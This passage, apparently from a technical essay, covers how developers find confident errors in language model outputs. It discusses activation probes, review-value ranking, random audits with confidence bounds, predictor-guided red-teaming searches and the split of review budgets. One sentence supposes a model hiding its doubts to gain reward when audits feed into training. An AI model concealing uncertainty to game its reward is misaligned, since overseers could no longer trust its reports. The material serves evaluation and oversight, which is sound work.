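Tan and colleagues tested how well several signals separate repeated errors from right answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets:

| Signal | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
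| The same probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance or worse on repeated errors, as one would expect from a signal based on agreement.

For the last row, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. This helps because different models often have different false beliefs. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated that error on only 9.6% of them. The overlap in errors can be much larger on other tasks, as it was among the judges that rated texts in the previous section, so a developer should measure it first.

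A probe on the second model can also work alone. On science questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered, a probe on Qwen's own activations reached 0.83 for repeated errors, and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's activations reached 0.87. A company that buys answers from a commercial service could therefore run a probe on an open model, without access to the service's activations.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured what a probe adds to a review queue. Three models answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The probe used activations from two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the answer's tokens.

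The table shows what each method caught when reviewers could check 20% of the answers. A trained classifier combined the output signals, token probabilities and P(True), into one score.

| Model | Share of errors that were confident | All errors caught, output signals | All errors caught, probe | Confident errors caught, output signals | Confident errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 38% | 45% | 25% | 40% |
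| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 38% | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 38% | 38% | 11% | 26% |

The probe caught more errors overall for Qwen and Gemma but tied for Llama, which made few confident errors. A random 20% of answers would contain about 20% of the confident errors. For Llama, the output signals found only 11%, worse than random selection, because a queue ordered by doubt filled up with answers that looked doubtful and left few places for those that looked confident.

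The probe still missed most confident errors. When it was trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. Wang also trained a probe on the activations of an untrained network, and it reached an AUROC of 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. The real probe's 0.70 to 0.77 on confident answers is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the 0.5 expected from chance.

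Developers who train a probe for this purpose should include enough confident errors in its training data. In *HACK*, raising the proportion of high-certainty errors in the training data to 65% produced a probe that handled these errors 1% to 5% better than existing methods.

### When finding an error is not enough

Some errors are easier to fix than others, so the output most likely to be wrong may not be the best one to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by

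review value = chance of error × ease of repair × harm / cost of review.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could correct the mistake only 10% of the time. Another has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer could always correct it from the table it cites. Review then has a 9% chance of fixing an error in the first answer and a 30% chance in the second. If the errors are equally harmful and the reviews take equal effort, the reviewer should check the second answer first.

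Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. The errors were artificial changes to correct answers, such as altered numbers or overstated conclusions.

| Ranking | Errors not reviewed | Errors remaining after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |

Nearly all of the 144 answers that each main ranking selected for review were wrong. There were 360 errors in total, so at least 60% would go unreviewed under any ranking. Ranking by chance of error selected about 43 errors that a reviewer could repair from the evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102.

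The size of the gain depends on how the benchmark defines success. The benchmark doesn't count withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct as a success, even though this would prevent harm in many products. The ranking also relied on assumptions about which types of error can be repaired, and the benchmark's repair rules depended on the same types. In a sample run of the review-value ranking, one type, claims with an overstated scope, never reached a reviewer. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the total was higher under the review-value ranking than under ranking by chance of error. A team that can block answers should therefore count blocking as a successful repair and set separate limits for severe harms.

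Review value still depends on an estimated chance of error, so it doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. If that estimate is 0.1% for a wrong answer, the answer will stay near the bottom of the queue unless the potential harm is enormous.

### Random audits of accepted outputs

A random audit gives every accepted output the same chance of being checked, whatever its estimated risk, so confident errors appear in the sample at roughly the same rate as among all accepted outputs. In the mammography trial, cancers diagnosed between screenings gave some indication of what the readers had missed. Most accepted outputs have no such follow-up, so an audit has to take its place.

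If a share *p* of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still consistent with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If an audit of 300 outputs finds no errors, the bound on the error rate is about 1%, which still allows about 80 escaped errors among 8,000 outputs. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 8 errors in 8,000, the developer would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

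When an audit finds errors, the bound rises:

| Errors found in 300 checks | Estimated error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Escaped errors in 8,000, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 80 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 126 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 205 |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 313 |

With the 2% error rate from the opening example, 300 checks would find six errors on average. From six errors, the developer could estimate that 160 had escaped, but could rule out only totals above about 313. Combining several weeks of audits narrows the range, as long as neither the model nor the mix of questions has changed.

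These bounds assume that auditors recognize every error. If they recognize only 80%, an audit of 300 outputs that finds no errors gives a bound of about 1.25%, or 100 errors in 8,000. Confident errors are often plausible, so auditors should check each output against a source or redo the calculation instead of judging whether it reads well. They also should not see the confidence score, since a score of 99% could lead them to look less closely.

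A developer can audit important outputs more heavily and correct for this afterwards by dividing the errors found in each group by the share of the group that was checked. Suppose 1,000 of the accepted outputs are medical and auditors check 200 of them, finding two errors. They also check 100 of the other 7,000 and find one. The estimate is

2 / (200/1,000) + 1 / (100/7,000) = 10 + 70 = 80 escaped errors.

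Most of the estimated total comes from the single error found in the larger group, so the estimate is very uncertain. If the audit had not found that error, the estimate would have been 10, even though the audit could not have ruled out about 200 errors in the larger group. Auditing medical outputs more heavily gives better information about them but makes the overall estimate less reliable.

Audits are an inefficient way to find individual errors. At a 2% error rate, finding one takes an average of 50 checks, compared with 3.3 in the review queue. Audits are mainly useful for measuring the escape rate and revealing patterns in the errors. The developer can also use the errors as labelled examples for a probe or as training data, though a training method that gives less weight to labels the model confidently disagrees with would suppress the audit's corrections. If audit results affect the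 model's reward, the audit rate must be high enough that the model can't expect to gain reward by hiding its doubts.

### Why testers should not follow the model's doubts

Red-teaming can find errors faster than random audits because testers choose where to look. To find errors that reviewers would miss, testers need to search the outputs that are accepted without review. They would find more errors among the outputs the model is least certain about. In the opening example, 30% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the accepted ones. But reviewers already see the uncertain outputs, so they would catch those errors without red-teaming.

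Choosing tests by the model's uncertainty also limits what testers can learn, because they keep returning to subjects where uncertainty already signals errors well and spend little time on those where it doesn't. A better measure of success is the number of failures in which the model's confidence was above the review threshold. An automated search can use this measure by scoring a test 1 only if the output is wrong and the system would have accepted it.

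The search then needs something else to guide it, such as a separate model that predicts where the model under test (the target) will fail. The predictor's own uncertainty is high for inputs unlike those already tested, even if the target answers them with complete confidence.

### Using the uncertainty of a failure predictor

In an early example, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used Bayesian red teaming to find offensive outputs from chat and image models. Its predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested input a predicted score and a range around it. The range is narrow near tested inputs and wide elsewhere. The method repeatedly fits the predictor to all results so far, chooses the most promising inputs from a large pool, tests them and adds the results.

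Scores run from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as a failure. Once the search has found a failure, an input's value is, apart from an adjustment for variety,

expected improvement = average of max(score, 0) over the scores the predictor considers plausible.

Suppose the predictor gives one input a score of −0.1 with certainty and gives another equal chances of scoring −0.6 or +0.2. The first input has an expected improvement of 0. The second has a lower average score, −0.2, but its expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the method tests the second input. A penalty for similarity to earlier failures keeps the search from collecting many versions of the same problem.

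Within 20,000 queries to one chat model, the version that also edits inputs found more than three times as many failures as the comparison methods, and the failures it found were more varied. That chat model is now very old, but later methods use the same approach.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, start with a better-informed predictor, which learns from how other models did on the same questions or from how similar a new question is to earlier ones. If models that fail one question usually fail another, testing the target model on one of them also gives information about the other.

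ProEval uses the predictor for two jobs. To estimate the target's overall error rate, it selects the questions whose results would most reduce uncertainty about the average. To find failures, it first keeps the questions that satisfy

predicted failure score + *β* × standard deviation ≥ failure threshold,

and then tests the one with the greatest uncertainty. A larger *β* admits questions that the predictor knows less about.

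In the four benchmarks used to count tests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, other methods needed between 8 and 65 times as many tests to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. The table shows how often tests of the same model produced a failure:

| How the questions were chosen | Yes-or-no reasoning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a benchmark | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| From a benchmark, by the predictor | 48.0% | 30.0% |
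| Newly written, without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Newly written, modelled on predicted failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Newly written, modelled on predicted failures and spread across topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Finding 30 failures takes about 100 tests at a 30% failure rate, but would take about 430 with random selection, which has a 7% failure rate. The advantage was smaller for newly written reasoning questions. Spreading them across topics made them more varied but produced fewer failures than writing them without guidance.

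The predictor's accuracy depends on the earlier results it learned from. Choosing past models that behave unlike the target increased the estimation error by up to 100 times in some comparisons. ProEval therefore groups models by their pattern of results and makes no estimate if the target's group contains fewer than three models. If only the target makes a particular confident error, other models' results contain no sign of it, so the predictor gives little reason to search that area until a test happens to reveal the error. ProEval's score also counts every failure equally, whatever the target's confidence, so a developer looking for escaped errors would need to change the score as described above.

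### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Majumdar and colleagues predict a robot's failures without running the tests. They use an image-editing model to alter photographs of ordinary scenes, such as by changing the lighting or adding a person. They measure how far each edited image lies from the training images in the robot's internal representation. They count images beyond a certain distance as unfamiliar and use the share within that distance as the predicted success rate.

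The cut-off is set using ordinary scenes. The robot succeeds on about 65% of them, so the cut-off marks about 35% as unfamiliar. If a change in lighting raises the share marked unfamiliar to 80%, the predicted success rate is 20%.

The researchers checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot under 12 changed conditions. The average difference between predicted and actual success rates was 10 percentage points for one control system and 19 for another. Each actual rate came from only about 20 trials, so part of the difference was probably due to chance.

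The researchers also used the predictions to decide where to collect new training data. They added about 100 demonstrations for each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no new data.

A developer could try the same approach with a language model by changing the language, format or length of ordinary prompts and measuring how unfamiliar the altered prompts are to the model. However, the experiments covered only robots, and the method can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the image, such as a heavier object. It would also miss a false belief about a familiar subject, because the input looks normal.

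### Dividing tests between categories

A predictor needs many comparable results, which a team testing a new product may not have. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use a simpler rule to divide tests between 12 categories of risk, such as made-up facts and poor estimates of uncertainty. CART tests each category early on and then uses Thompson sampling for most later choices. For every category, this method draws a random number from the range of failure rates that fit the results so far:

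draw from Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1).

It tests the category with the highest draw. The Beta distribution is wide when there are few results and narrows as they accumulate, as these three categories show:

| Category | Tests | Failures | Average draw | Chance of a higher draw than category A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 0.32 | |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 47% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

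Category B has produced no failures, but one test is too little evidence to abandon it, so testers following the rule choose it almost as often as A. They have already tested category C enough, so they rarely choose it again. The range measures the testers' uncertainty about a category and doesn't depend on the target's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues found that this adaptive search had a higher failure rate than replaying a fixed set of prompts in nearly every comparison, with the largest gap for agents that use tools. They warn that these rates don't show how common failures are in real use, because the search returns to categories that have produced failures. The measured failure rate for the same target also ranged from 8% to 77%, depending on which models wrote the tests and judged the answers. People should therefore confirm a sample of the failures before a developer acts on them.

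### Splitting the budget

In the opening example, all 2,000 checks go to the least certain outputs. Suppose the developer instead moves the last 500, where only 8% of outputs are wrong, to audits and directed search:

| Use of the checks | Checks | Share wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain outputs | 1,500 | 37% | 560 |
| Random sample of accepted outputs | 300 | 2.4% | 7 |
| Accepted outputs chosen by a failure predictor | 200 | 10% | 20 |
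| Total | 2,000 | | 587 |

The new split catches 13 fewer errors than reviewing only uncertain outputs, which caught 600, but it gives the developer an estimate of how many errors go uncaught and 27 examples of errors that the confidence signal missed. If those examples lead to a repair that prevents even 20 errors in the next batch, that more than makes up for the 13. The 10% figure for the failure predictor is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the actual value.

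Developers should decide the size of an audit before starting it, because the size depends on the error rate they need to rule out, not on how many errors the audit catches. The minimum number of checks is 3 divided by that rate, so ruling out a 1% error rate takes at least 300 checks. Audits need to be larger when a system is new, has just been fine-tuned, or has a new release from its supplier, because nobody yet knows how often its confident outputs are wrong.

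The developer can split the remaining checks between uncertain outputs and directed search by comparing how many errors each found recently. If the last 100 reviews of uncertain outputs found 8 errors and the last 100 directed checks found 12 of similar severity, the developer should move some reviews to directed search. The balance will shift back as testers run out of errors that are easy to find. Where errors differ in harm or ease of repair, it is better to compare review value than error counts.

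Results from the three uses have to stay separate, because only the random audit supports an estimate for all accepted outputs. In the table, 10% of the directed checks found an error. Applying that rate to all 8,500 accepted outputs would give 850 escaped errors, but the true number is about 200.

Testers can in turn use the audit to decide where to search. If three of the seven errors found in the audit concern the same subject, testers should direct their next checks at that subject. Until those checks show how widespread the problem is, reviewers should see every output on that subject, however confident the model is.
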